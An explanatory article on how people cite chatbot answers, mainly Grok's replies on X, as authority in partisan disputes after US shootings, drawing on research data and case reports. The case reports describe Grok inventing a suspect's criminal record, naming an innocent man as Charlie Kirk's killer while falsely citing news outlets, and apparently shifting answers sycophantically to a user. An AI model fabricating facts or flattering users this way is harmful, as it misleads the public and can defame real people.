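# Chatbot answers cited as authority in partisan arguments over violent crimes

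## How chatbot answers enter arguments about violent crimes

After a shooting or other public attack in the United States, people on social media argue about who did it, why, and which political side the attacker belongs to. Since 2025, many of them have asked an AI chatbot, a program that writes replies to typed messages, and cited its answer as though it came from a neutral authority. Most research on this concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX), which answers questions publicly on the social network X. People can cite ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in the same way, but those chatbots normally answer in private, so their answers enter the argument only when a user shares them.

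A contested violent incident is a real killing or attack whose perpetrator, motive, facts or political meaning people dispute along party lines. People usually argue first about the perpetrator's identity, since police may have no name to release for hours or days. Once a name is out, attention turns to party registration, the affiliation that voters in many US states record when they register. Registration reveals little about why someone carried out an attack, even though it looks like hard evidence of allegiance, and some states record no party. Motive takes longer to establish because it rests on messages, writings and interviews that investigators release slowly, if at all. People also dispute whether a photo or video is genuine, and whether a party or politician shares the blame. A chatbot can produce a confident paragraph about who shares the blame, which no record can settle, as well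 as about registration, which a voter file can.

People who ask a chatbot to check something seem mostly to ask whether a claim is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok to check something, on any subject. Of the questions with a recovered answer, 89.8% concerned whether a claim was true, and about 5% whether an image or video was authentic. The 5% is probably too low, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", and someone who suspects a fake video may well write "is this AI?" instead.

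### Tags, screenshots and links

A public chatbot account is a chatbot that answers in a public thread when a user tags it. Grok has worked this way on X since 7 March 2025, the date from which *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected its replies. A user types "@grok is this true?" under a post and the answer appears below, after a median of 59 seconds in Wack and Warren's sample. That question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. It is a verification request if the user wants to know whether the claim is true, and a rhetorical request if the user only wants to mock or pressure the person who posted it. Because the words can be identical, readers have to guess from the context.

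Onlookers here can see the disputed post, the question, the answer and the order in which they appeared, so they don't have to take the arguer's word that Grok produced the reply. It is much harder for them to see what the reply is based on. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unspecified reports or searches and the rest offered no support.

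Part of the public record also disappears quickly. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) went back to 41,735 Grok replies after 48 hours and could retrieve only 85% of them. When they spot-checked the missing replies, the user's question had disappeared too in most cases. An unanswered tag means little, because Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that mentioned it.

Few people see a tagged answer where it first appears. Half of the replies in the same study had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that opened the threads had a median of 39,304. An answer reaches a larger audience only if someone repeats it, and Mei and colleagues saw users quote old Grok posts to support a point instead of asking again. Each post on X also has a button that opens Grok's explanation of the post in a chat window, and other people see that answer only if the user copies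 it.

People usually copy a chatbot's answer into an argument as a screenshot citation, an image of the answer posted as evidence, typically without the full conversation. This works with any chatbot and on any platform. Readers see only what is in the image and have to trust the poster about the rest. The user may have told the chatbot to argue for one side, or asked the same question several times and kept the answer that suited them. The image may omit both the date and the model version. It may also be fake, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking a screenshot.

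A link to the conversation removes some of these doubts. OpenAI promotes links as a replacement for the "old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots" in its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*. A link from a personal account opens a snapshot of the conversation that does not automatically include later messages, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A link from a business or university workspace opens only for eligible members of that workspace, so it cannot serve as public evidence.

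Claude's links work much like ChatGPT's personal ones. Anyone can open the snapshot, but it leaves out files that the user attached, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. Someone who uploaded a doctored police document and asked for a summary could therefore share a link that shows the summary but not the document. A screenshot still has advantages over a link for someone trying to win an argument, because readers don't have to click on anything and the poster decides where to crop.

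### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a user tags Grok under a post which asserts that an attacker was a registered Democrat. If the user asks only "is this true?", Grok has to take the claim from the post, along with any false assumption in it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes how researchers tested six commercial chatbots with 2,100 questions about same-day news over two weeks in February 2026. Many of the chatbots got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but performance dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly off. Asking why "the Democratic gunman" did it, when nobody knows how the gunman voted, introduces that kind of faulty premise.

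A user's wording can also reveal what they hope to hear, and chatbots are prone to sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe. Mei and colleagues saw little of this in Grok's public replies, but their impression came from reading conversations, not from a test that changed only the user's apparent opinion.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any conversation starts. It can set the tone of an answer, the sources to favour and the handling of political questions. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but in July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the published history did not contain a line that the company had blamed for a run of antisemitic replies. Readers therefore cannot be certain which instructions were in force when Grok wrote a particular answer.

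Next, a chatbot may search the web or a platform's posts before it answers, a step called retrieval. According to X's help page, Grok can search public X posts and the web or answer from its training alone. The model then generates text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the instructions, the question, any search results and the text it has already written. This process does not make the wording more tentative when the evidence is weak. X warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information".

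Early rumours enter chatbot answers mainly through web searches. A model's training ended before the attack, so it has to search for anything specific about the attacker, and in the first hours it may find little except posts by people who are guessing. In July 2025, for example, users asked Grok for its surname. It has none, so the search returned the most popular false answer, which came from a viral meme about an earlier incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison quotes xAI's account of the fault, which the company tried to fix by changing the system prompt. A search for a shooter's name can fail in the same way until police identify someone. The episode also suggests that a chatbot's own earlier mistakes can come back to it as search results once enough people have repeated them.

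Bobek and colleagues found that users asked for verification a median of about six hours after the post in question. After many attacks, officials have not yet given an account by then. When a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, Grok posted the name of the wrong man before officials had identified a suspect, CBS News reported. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has routinely put claims to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing its own verdicts. It warns against relying on them for breaking news.

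S. Shyam Sundar, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, told CBS News that the problem is that chatbots predict the most likely next word and do no reporting from the scene. This somewhat oversimplifies chatbots with a search tool, which can find and repeat a police statement once there is one. But it fits the first hours after a crime well enough, when there may be no statement to find.

### The machine heuristic

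Sundar also gave the usual explanation for why people cite machines. In *The MAIN Model* (2008), a theory of how people judge whether online information is credible, he argued that people with too much to read fall back on mental shortcuts, which features of the technology can trigger. One shortcut, the machine heuristic, is to assume that a machine is more objective than a person. They reason that if a computer selected a news story, no editor's ideology can have influenced the choice.

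Sundar drew the idea from an experiment he had run with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories, which the researchers attributed to news editors, other users, the computer or the participants' own selection. They rated the stories as better when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. After seeing this result, Sundar proposed the machine heuristic as the probable reason. Overall, participants rated the stories highest when they thought other users had chosen them, which Sundar put down to a different shortcut, the assumption that whatever many people like must be good.

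Yang and Sundar's *Machine heuristic* (2024) later used three surveys, with 1,129 people in total, to develop a seven-item scale of how strongly a person holds the belief. The labels people attached to machines included "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

The theory predicts that citing a chatbot helps someone arguing about a shooting. Opponents assume that a stranger from the other side has a motive to slant the facts. A chatbot has no party or friends in the thread, so the person citing it may hope that its answer will seem free of that motive. Sundar made the same comparison after Kirk's death, telling CBS News that "chances are people trust the machine more than they do the random human".

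The gain is probably smaller than that. Sundar himself expects a human-like manner to weaken the effect, and X advertises Grok as having "a twist of humor and a dash of rebellion". Musk's political prominence also makes it easy for opponents to reject Grok's answers. Mei and colleagues saw some users dismiss Grok as Musk's mouthpiece, while others called it a captive of the left.

In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, under the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who believed that machines are objective gave higher ratings for credibility and accuracy and saw less bias. Across the whole sample, however, ratings did not differ significantly between the human and the bot. A difference appeared only among the strongest believers, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. The benefit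 of citing a machine therefore probably depends on the reader, and party may matter as much as any general belief about computers.

### Community Notes

X users can also check claims through Community Notes, X's own correction system. Volunteers write short notes on posts, classify each post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and rate one another's notes for helpfulness. The scoring program estimates each rater's leanings from past ratings and discounts approval that those leanings would explain. To be displayed, a note therefore needs support from people who usually disagree, not just a simple majority. X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so Community Notes never publicly confirms a true claim. This rule hid all 2,981 notes vouching for posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Of the 1,608 questioned posts about crime, law and safety, 20.6% drew a note of some kind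 and 3.7% had one on display. Across all subjects, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first user had asked Grok, and during those hours a chatbot's reply may be the only verdict in the thread.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the practice using several methods, each with its own limits. Records of public posts show what people ask and how often, but rarely whether anyone changed their mind. Journalists' case reports follow one attack closely, but journalists tend to write them when a chatbot has made a striking mistake, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Accuracy tests can produce an error rate, but only if somebody already knows the right answers, which is rarely true on the day of a shooting. Surveys measure how much people say they trust chatbots, and experiments measure how a chatbot's answer affects their beliefs, usually outside a live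 argument.

Research on public posts focuses mainly on Grok because its answers are public. When a user tags Grok on X, anyone with access to X's data can collect the question, the answer and the time. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected more than 1.5 million English-language requests this way for *@Grok Is This True?*, covering both Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI search company that also ran an account on X. Researchers have no similar archive of screenshots, which have no tag to search for, and the chatbot companies hold the private conversations behind them.

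These findings may not hold for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because people who tag Grok ask in public, on one platform. The model behind the Grok account has also changed several times since researchers collected most of the data. Most exchanges in the large collections are not about violence. Bobek and colleagues' classifier labelled 11.9% of their exchanges as touching on crime, and posts about crime, law and safety make up about 5% of Wack and Warren's sample. Both categories are far broader than politically disputed attacks, so percentages for Grok use as a whole are at best a rough guide to how people use it after a shooting.

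## What public posts show about who asks chatbots and why

People on X mentioned Grok about 1.27 million times a day in early 2026, according to figures that RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, exported from a social media monitoring tool. On 28 February, the first day of a new conflict in the Middle East, mentions rose to 1.8 million, and many of those users wanted Grok to provide or check claims about events there. A few days later, Musk told people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

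Use seems to have grown quickly. Mei and colleagues counted an average of 23,194 mentions an hour between August and November 2025, or about 557,000 a day. If the two tools count the same thing, the daily number more than doubled within a few months.

It is harder to tell whether an attack inside the United States has the same effect as a war. Mei's team found that English-language use was fairly steady apart from a sharp rise between 27 August and 1 September 2025. They tentatively connect the rise with a marketing video posted by Grok's account on 27 August, which drew more than 78 million views. But a mass shooting at a Catholic church in Minneapolis happened the same day, and the effects of the two events cannot be separated using total counts. The researchers report no comparable rise after the killing of Charlie Kirk on 10 September, but many people may still have asked about it. English-language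 mentions averaged about 300,000 a day, so 30,000 extra questions in a day would have raised the total by only a tenth.

Most mentions of Grok are not requests to check anything. In the February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity, which implies roughly 22 million interactions altogether. The total has changed with revisions to the paper. It was almost 1.4 million when the news site Indicator covered the work in January 2026, and it is 1,555,275 in the newest version, from September 2026, as Wack and Warren report. That version has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. All three counts end in September 2025.

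### What people ask for

Two teams sorted samples of exchanges by purpose. Bobek and colleagues drew a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025. They used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to label each message with one purpose and any number of topics. As a check, two research assistants labelled 500 exchanges by hand. They agreed with each other fairly well on purpose (0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less well on topic (0.56).

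Mei and colleagues analyzed 41,735 English-language exchanges from 15 August to 17 November 2025. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each exchange with one or more purposes. Agreement between its labels and those of two of the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.70.

| Purpose | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| Checking a claim | 17.8% | 21.7% |
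| Supporting one's own argument | included in debate | 18.9% |
| Debate | 12.5% | 13.5% (with Grok itself) |
| Humour or creative requests | 9.9% (humour only) | 12.4% |

The difference between 17.8% and 21.7% for checking claims may come from how the two teams classified messages rather than from a change in behaviour. Bobek's team had to choose one purpose for a message that both questioned a claim and argued against it, while Mei's team could count it under both. The 7.6% in *@Grok Is This True?* is lower still, possibly because it counts only English requests. About half of posts that tag Grok are in other languages, so this would explain much of the gap if the 7.6% is a share of interactions in all languages.

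Arguing is less common than asking for information, but between 19% and 32% of the exchanges in Mei's sample involved supporting an argument or debating with Grok, depending on how many had both labels. Bobek's debate category is broad, covering questions such as "Who is right?" as well as whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer.

Mei and colleagues read 1,002 Grok exchanges in their full threads to see how people use it in arguments. Some users opened with phrases like "isn't it the case that", which make the answer they want fairly clear. One person had Grok explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together" and then asked why it was relevant to people in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Another kept asking for the names of anti-vaccine advocates who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time. Each had already reached a conclusion and used Grok to find support for it. After a shooting,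 someone could similarly ask for ten attackers from the other party and get a list in which every name is correct.

These uses, like fact-checking, were more common deep in a thread than in opening posts, which suggests that people often bring Grok in once a disagreement has started. This also makes their purpose hard to judge. When the researchers labelled exchanges by hand, one of their common disagreements was whether a user wanted information or support for their side of an argument.

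People who tag Grok more than once are more likely to argue and less likely to seek verification. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, debate made up 18.6% of messages from users who appeared more than once and 10.3% from users who appeared only once, while verification made up 15% and 20.2%. About 77% of users appeared only once, but some of them may have tagged Grok many times in exchanges that the researchers did not collect. The real difference between occasional and frequent users is therefore probably larger than these figures show.

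### Rhetorical requests

Some people who type "@grok is this true?" have already made up their minds. Wack and Warren tried to measure how common this is by having Claude read each message and the post it replied to, without Grok's answer, and judge whether the user sincerely wanted to know. Claude coded 24.4% of the 47,899 messages as rhetorical or as containing no question, even though every message contained a fact-checking phrase.

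The real share is probably lower than 24.4%. About 12% of the messages replied to posts that had since disappeared, so Claude had little context for classifying them, and its instructions grouped unclassifiable messages with those that were not verification requests. Among the 36,675 messages under original posts that were still online, Claude coded 31,696 as sincere and the other 13.6% as not. Two people checked Claude's coding of Grok's verdicts, but not its coding of sincerity.

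Other counts are even lower. Renault's team excluded roughly 5% of answers as humorous. Bobek and colleagues labelled 9.9% of messages as humour and 0.4% as harassment, a category that includes "Define woke for this idiot". None of these categories quite matches a rhetorical request, because a person can mock someone with a polite question.

In political threads the share may be much higher. *'Grok, is this true?'* (Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues, 2026) covers 525 replies that tagged Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders. The replies date from 7 March to 18 May 2025, the day of a general election. Three researchers coded every reply. Only 12.8% sought or checked information. Another 15.8% accused a politician of misconduct, 14.9% stereotyped an ideology, and 47.2% were innuendo, hinting at a criticism without stating it. One user asked Grok for only the name of the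 most dishonest politician in Portugal.

The researchers conclude that people used Grok mainly as a rhetorical resource, not to check facts. The innuendo category is weak support for this because it contains every message whose tone the coders could not determine. In one example, a user asks which group owns a newspaper that a party leader writes for, which someone might sincerely want to know. But even without that category, openly hostile messages outnumber those seeking information by more than two to one.

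The share of messages that were requests for information also varied by politician. It was 24.4% under posts by André Ventura, who leads the far-right party Chega, and 4.5% under posts by Mariana Mortágua of the far-left Bloco de Esquerda. When politicians comment on a shooting and people reply, the Portuguese figures may be a better guide to those threads than averages for all of X.

The asker's motive also doesn't determine how people use the answer. Someone may ask Grok out of curiosity, and another person in the thread can then quote the reply against an opponent.

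### Which party asks, and about whose posts

Users who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, according to *@Grok Is This True?*, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The paper's newest version still reports both patterns. The political make-up of X cannot explain the difference between the bots, since both answered there. Some users apparently choose a bot based on their party or something related to it, such as their opinion of Musk.

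Democrats and Republicans both asked more often about posts by Republicans. This suggests that people don't tag a chatbot only to attack the other side. Republicans who ask about a Republican's post may doubt it or hope the chatbot will back it up in front of critics. Republican accounts might also get more attention on X or make more claims that sound doubtful. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from other accounts.

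Community Notes has a similar imbalance. *Request a Note* (2025) found that, among posts for which users had requested a note, contributors were more likely to write one when the post's author leaned right. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect contributors' political preferences in choosing what to check.

People who tag Grok under an opponent's post can't count on it to judge the post false. Where Grok gave a clear verdict in Wack and Warren's sample, it judged 51.4% of the questioned posts true, and 53.2% of those about crime, law and safety. These verdicts may be wrong. In the newest version of Renault's paper, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Americans seem to know that Grok's verdicts are split roughly evenly. In a September 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, the median respondent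 guessed that Grok answers "true" between 45% and 54% of the time.

The answers that people cite are probably much less balanced. A user who dislikes Grok's reply can delete the question, ask again in different words, or not mention the reply, while someone who likes it has good reason to quote it.

### Grok as arbiter and as shield

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, describe Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" that people call on in polarised political debates. They collected 182,707 threads containing 1,098,394 posts from March to early October 2025. Software grouped the threads by subject, and the researchers labelled the groups and read examples. The ten largest groups included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian politicians stood out for competence and credibility, and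 Grok chose Peter Obi.

This is reasonable evidence that people ask Grok to settle political disputes. The researchers also write that its answers carry authority "precisely because users perceive them as neutral and objective", but they did not measure this. They did not survey users or code reactions for signs that people thought Grok was neutral. Someone who asks Grok to pick a winner may believe it is impartial, but may equally expect it to take their side or want to catch it being biased.

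People might also cite Grok because it protects them from abuse. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that invoked Grok with 50 that people wrote in their own words. The corrections covered five kinds of false claim, including claims that mass shootings were staged and false stories about immigrants and crime. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections (72%) had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok. Among those who wrote their own, seven of the ten who corrected claims about staged shootings were attacked, as were six of the ten who corrected stories about immigrants and crime.

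Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. A count of zero in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, far below 72%.

But the design may have exaggerated the difference. Caramancion included only corrections that received at least one reply. When a user tags Grok, Grok's own answer could satisfy that condition even if no person responded. The Grok group also included users who only asked whether a claim was true, which is gentler than telling a stranger they are wrong. People who prefer to ask Grok may also be less combative to begin with.

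Insults aimed at Grok did not count as personal attacks either. Mei and colleagues found criticism of Grok's behaviour in 7.9% of exchanges, mostly during debates with it. Bringing in Grok may therefore redirect some hostility without reducing it much. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to correct a post with or without Grok.

Paisana and colleagues noticed a more aggressive version of the same tactic and call it "argumentation by proxy". A user words the question so that Grok will make the accusation, apparently to avoid being responsible for it. After an attack, for example, someone could ask Grok which party's rhetoric inspired the gunman, as a way to blame one party while seeming only to ask a question.

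### How far the answers travel

Most tagged answers reach very few people, whoever they are aimed at. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, and the median in Mei's later sample was about 20 views. In either case, the viewers could be just the person who asked, the person they were arguing with and a few passers-by.

Migliarini and colleagues compared Grok's replies with human replies in the same threads, leaving out the opening posts. Grok's replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer responses. The researchers call this an "engagement gap" and suggest that people have little reason to engage with a neutral voice that has no identity or reputation. A simpler explanation for the lower number of responses may be that people have nothing to add once Grok has answered the question.

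Quote posts did not follow this pattern. Grok's replies averaged 0.68 quotes each, compared with 0.55 for human replies. Quoting a post on X shows it to one's own followers with a comment attached, so quoting a Grok reply is the closest thing in this dataset to citing Grok. The margins of error overlap slightly and the averages do not adjust for differences between threads, so the gap is at most a hint that people find Grok more useful to quote than to talk to.

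The dataset also seems to overrepresent popular threads. Grok's replies in it averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 for the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues revisited after 48 hours. Migliarini's team acknowledge that their collection method may favour busy or controversial threads. Their figures may describe exchanges about a much-discussed shooting better than ordinary ones, but nobody has checked.

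Wack and Warren coded 30.4% of Grok's answers as giving a source, but even these may be hard for readers to check, because the count includes answers that only named a news outlet or an institution. Presumably fewer gave a link that readers could open.

### Grok and Community Notes

People who can get a verdict from Grok in about a minute may have less reason to write or request Community Notes. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have studied two different things.

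Bobek and colleagues found that, of the 69,157 posts users had asked Grok about for any purpose, 4.9% had a Community Note of some kind and 0.9% had a displayed one. Among posts about crime, 6.9% had some kind of note. After adjusting for topic, popularity and other differences, the researchers found that posts with more Grok requests were no more or less likely to get a displayed note. Political posts had about 29% lower odds of getting one, which is unsurprising given how notes qualify for display.

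In 85.7% of the cases where a note eventually appeared, someone had already tagged Grok. The median displayed note appeared 21 hours after the post, compared with about six hours for a verification request. By early 2026, notes had become more common on questioned posts but were hardly any faster relative to Grok requests. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had one before the first user asked Grok.

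Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou studied participation in Community Notes as a whole. Indicator reports that they used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project what participation would have been without it. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. This does not contradict Bobek's result, because Grok could draw volunteers away from the programme without changing which posts get notes.

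Still, a projection of this kind attributes to Grok the effects of anything else that changed in the same months. Renault's team also saw a substantial fall in the number of proposed notes but did not claim that Grok had caused it. Volunteer fatigue may explain the fall. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* describes signs of fatigue among contributors, who see roughly 90% of notes go unpublished.

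AI now also writes many Community Notes. X accepted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers have contributed to an 86% increase in the daily number of notes rated helpful. A single AI system writes 41% of all proposed notes. Someone who cites a Community Note in an argument because they trust people more than chatbots may be citing a note written by AI, although human raters still have to approve it.

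### How much of this concerns violent crime

None of these datasets isolates disputes over violent crimes, but Bobek and colleagues' sample gives a rough idea of how few there might be. Debate accounts for 12.5% of messages, and crime is a topic in 11.9% of exchanges. If the two were independent, about 1.5% of exchanges (0.125 × 0.119) would involve both, or some 2,500 of the 169,137.

Crime and debate are unlikely to be independent categories. Jokes, small talk and requests to edit pictures probably seldom concern crime, so crime should make up a larger share of the remaining messages, including the debates. Crime also divides people politically, which would increase the overlap. But people who hear about a crime may mainly want to know whether it happened, and the classifier would count their questions as verification rather than debate. The overlap cannot exceed the 11.9% of exchanges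 that concern crime, or about 20,100, and labelling mistakes make any lower figure uncertain.

Few of these exchanges are likely to be about a contested violent incident in the United States, because fewer than half of the messages are in English and the sample ends in May 2025, more than three months before Kirk's death.

Wack and Warren's data are more recent, but their crime category covers more than violent crime and may miss posts in which people argue about an attacker's party. A program sorted posts by keyword, and its list for crime, law and safety includes "fraud", "scam" and "lawsuit" as well as "murder" and "shooting". A post that mentions both a killing and the Republicans can match the crime and politics lists equally well, in which case the program puts it under politics.

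The 20 corrections about supposedly staged shootings in Caramancion's study are the closest match to the subject. Fact-checkers had already rejected that conspiracy theory, so we can learn little from them about the first hours after an attack, when nobody has the facts.

All of these studies also leave out screenshots, private conversations and most other chatbots. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a dispute in which critics challenged a journalist's post comparing two states. She replied with a screenshot of Grok supporting her post in answer to another user's question. A dataset of tagged replies might contain that question, but it would not show that she had used the answer to defend her post. Other users then asked Perplexity, which first agreed with her but changed its answer when someone reworded the question.

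This gap matters because screenshots can reach far more people than tagged replies do. One screenshot post about an attack drew 1.8 million views.

Researchers could assemble the missing evidence, at least for tagged replies. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* introduces a public dashboard of the posts that drew the most English-language fact-checking requests, so a researcher could start with the days after a particular attack. Migliarini and colleagues have released the identifiers of the posts in their threads, which continue past the date of Kirk's killing. Anyone with access to X's data could retrieve the posts about his death that users haven't deleted, and see who tagged Grok, what they asked and what they did with the answer.

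## Case reports from shootings and attacks, 2025 to 2026

The clearest case of someone citing a chatbot screenshot after an attack comes from Idaho. On 29 June 2025 a gunman killed two firefighters and injured another in Coeur d'Alene. Authorities found the suspect, 20-year-old Wess Roley, dead at the scene, and people on social media quickly began posting about his background. The next day an X user posted screenshots of a Grok answer about him. According to the answer, police arrested Roley in 2024 for attacking a woman with a knife, prosecutors charged him with a felony, and he pleaded guilty to misdemeanour assault. The answer also included claims that he had threatened his family and was under a no-contact order.

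Tuquero (2025), in *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley*, found no support for any of this. The sheriff's office told Tuquero, who writes for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that a national check of adult records had turned up nothing. Officials in the Arizona county where Roley once lived found no cases either. The sheriff's office knew Roley from five minor encounters over trespassing and welfare checks, but no relative had requested the welfare checks. A lieutenant pointed out that courts sometimes seal juvenile records, but that can't explain the lack of records supporting Grok's story, because Roley was an adult throughout 2024.

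The no-contact order may be a garbled version of a real one. Roley's mother once petitioned for an order of protection, and divorce records from 2015 list Roley among the people a court order protected. Grok may have confused the child the order protected with the person it restrained, though nobody has traced where its answer came from.

Other accounts repeated Grok's claims, and one of their posts drew 1.8 million views. Tuquero does not say whether that post included the screenshots or only the claims. The correction came faster than usual. The sheriff told reporters on 30 June, the day the screenshots appeared, that his office had found no criminal history, and PolitiFact published its check on 1 July. But Grok's answer gave a year, a weapon, a charge and a plea, so it read like reporting from court records, and few readers would have called the court to check.

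Tuquero doesn't connect the screenshots with either party, and an invented knife attack doesn't obviously help either one. The case is therefore better evidence of how a screenshot spreads than of partisan use.

### Melissa Hortman

Two weeks earlier, Grok had contradicted its owner, Elon Musk, about a political killing. In the early hours of 14 June 2025, a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state representative and former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband. The gunman also wounded John Hoffman, a Democratic state senator, and his wife. Within hours of the news, before anyone knew who the gunman was, Musk wrote that "the far left is murderously violent". His post quoted another that listed attacks by people with supposedly left-wing views, and it went out to his 220 million followers, according to The London Economic (2025).

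A user who seems to have sided with Musk then asked Grok why the left was so murderously violent, and added, "They don't seem so tolerant." Grok replied that the claim "isn't backed by evidence", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025). Grok rejected the premise even though the question was strongly leading.

Grok's reply was about the left in general and did not establish why this gunman attacked. Later reporting weakened Musk's attribution. The man accused of the killings, who had not been convicted at that point, had a list of at least 45 targets, all Democrats, and The Daily Beast cited reports suggesting that he opposed abortion and supported Trump. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, had posted the suspect's photo with a remark about what happens when "Marxists don't get their way". He deleted it after heavy criticism.

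Grok had also answered a broader question, about which side had been more violent since 2016. On 17 June, Musk called that answer a "major fail" and wrote that he was "working on it". Another user immediately asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, and it replied that it did not "fully agree". That user may have wanted to see Musk's product contradict him in public, and was probably not looking for information about Minnesota.

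News outlets gave the contradiction much of its publicity. Gizmodo built a story around it, and Fast Company (2025) returned to it a month later. The answer was useful to Musk's critics because people who suspect that he controls Grok have more reason to believe its answers when they contradict him. This reason has little to do with the machine heuristic. Musk's supporters could have dismissed the same answer from ChatGPT more easily.

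### Charlie Kirk

A gunman shot Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. Chatbots gave false answers about whether Kirk had died, who shot him and which party the suspect belonged to.

Chatbots also wrongly described Kirk as alive. The day after the shooting, Perplexity's account on X wrote that he was "still alive", according to *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025), a report from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Grok described authentic video of the shooting as satire. When a user asked whether Kirk could have survived the wound, Grok answered that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh", Futurism reported. CBS News found a dozen posts from the following day in which Grok described Kirk as alive.

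Grok also gave correct answers during the same period. By that Thursday morning it acknowledged that Kirk had been killed, though it still mentioned an unrelated "meme video", according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. Each reply comes from a separate run of the model, often with a new search, so a correct answer in one thread does not prevent a false one in another. Someone who wanted to claim that the shooting was staged could quote a false reply and ignore the accurate ones.

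Mistakes about the gunman had more obvious political value. While police were still searching, a rumour on X named a man as the killer and described him as a registered Democrat from Utah. When people asked Grok whether this was true, it confirmed the name "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", but none of the three had reported it. The man was a 77-year-old retired banker who had been in Toronto at the time.

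CBS News identified 10 Grok posts that named the wrong suspect. Grok eventually posted that it had made a mistake, but the man's name and face were already circulating. He told reporters he was shocked by thousands of posts calling him the culprit, according to eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. People on X had started the rumour without Grok's help. Grok added the false claim that news organisations had confirmed it, including one that conservatives tend to trust and two that liberals do.

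On 12 September, Utah's governor named the suspect in custody as Tyler Robinson, and the argument turned to his politics. In one post that morning, Grok called him a registered Republican. In others, it correctly called him a nonpartisan voter, since voter records list no party for him. In September 2026, a judge ruled that prosecutors had enough evidence to try Robinson for murder and allowed them to seek the death penalty (Putterman, 2026, *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later*). He has pleaded not guilty to all charges.

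One exchange shows how a user could get the answer they wanted. *AI chatbots share blame for confusion in wake of Charlie Kirk shooting*, from the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that Grok first told a user that Robinson opposed Trump's MAGA movement but that his father supported it. The user replied that Robinson's social media posts suggested the opposite. Grok then called him a registered Republican from a family that appeared to support MAGA. About an hour later, another Grok post described him as having no known political affiliation.

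The Blaze suggests sycophancy as a possible cause, which fits the sequence of answers. But the follow-up also introduced a new subject, Robinson's social media posts, which may have led Grok to different search results. A single exchange isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Within a couple of hours, Grok had given one answer that suited people who blamed the left, another that suited people who blamed the right, and a third that suited people who wanted to keep party out of it. The news reports quote these answers without recording who reposted them.

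NewsGuard did find one clear citation, of an AI-generated Google summary. Pro-Kremlin sources cited the summary as proof of their claim that Kirk had been on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian database of perceived enemies. According to the summary, the database had added him in 2024. NewsGuard searched the database for his name and found nothing. Google responded that the summary broke its policies and that it was taking action.

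Another Google summary wrongly identified the last person to question Kirk before the shooting as the man the FBI was looking for. By the next morning, the same search no longer produced the error. This is better than a false post staying online, but later readers cannot check what Google displayed unless somebody kept a copy.

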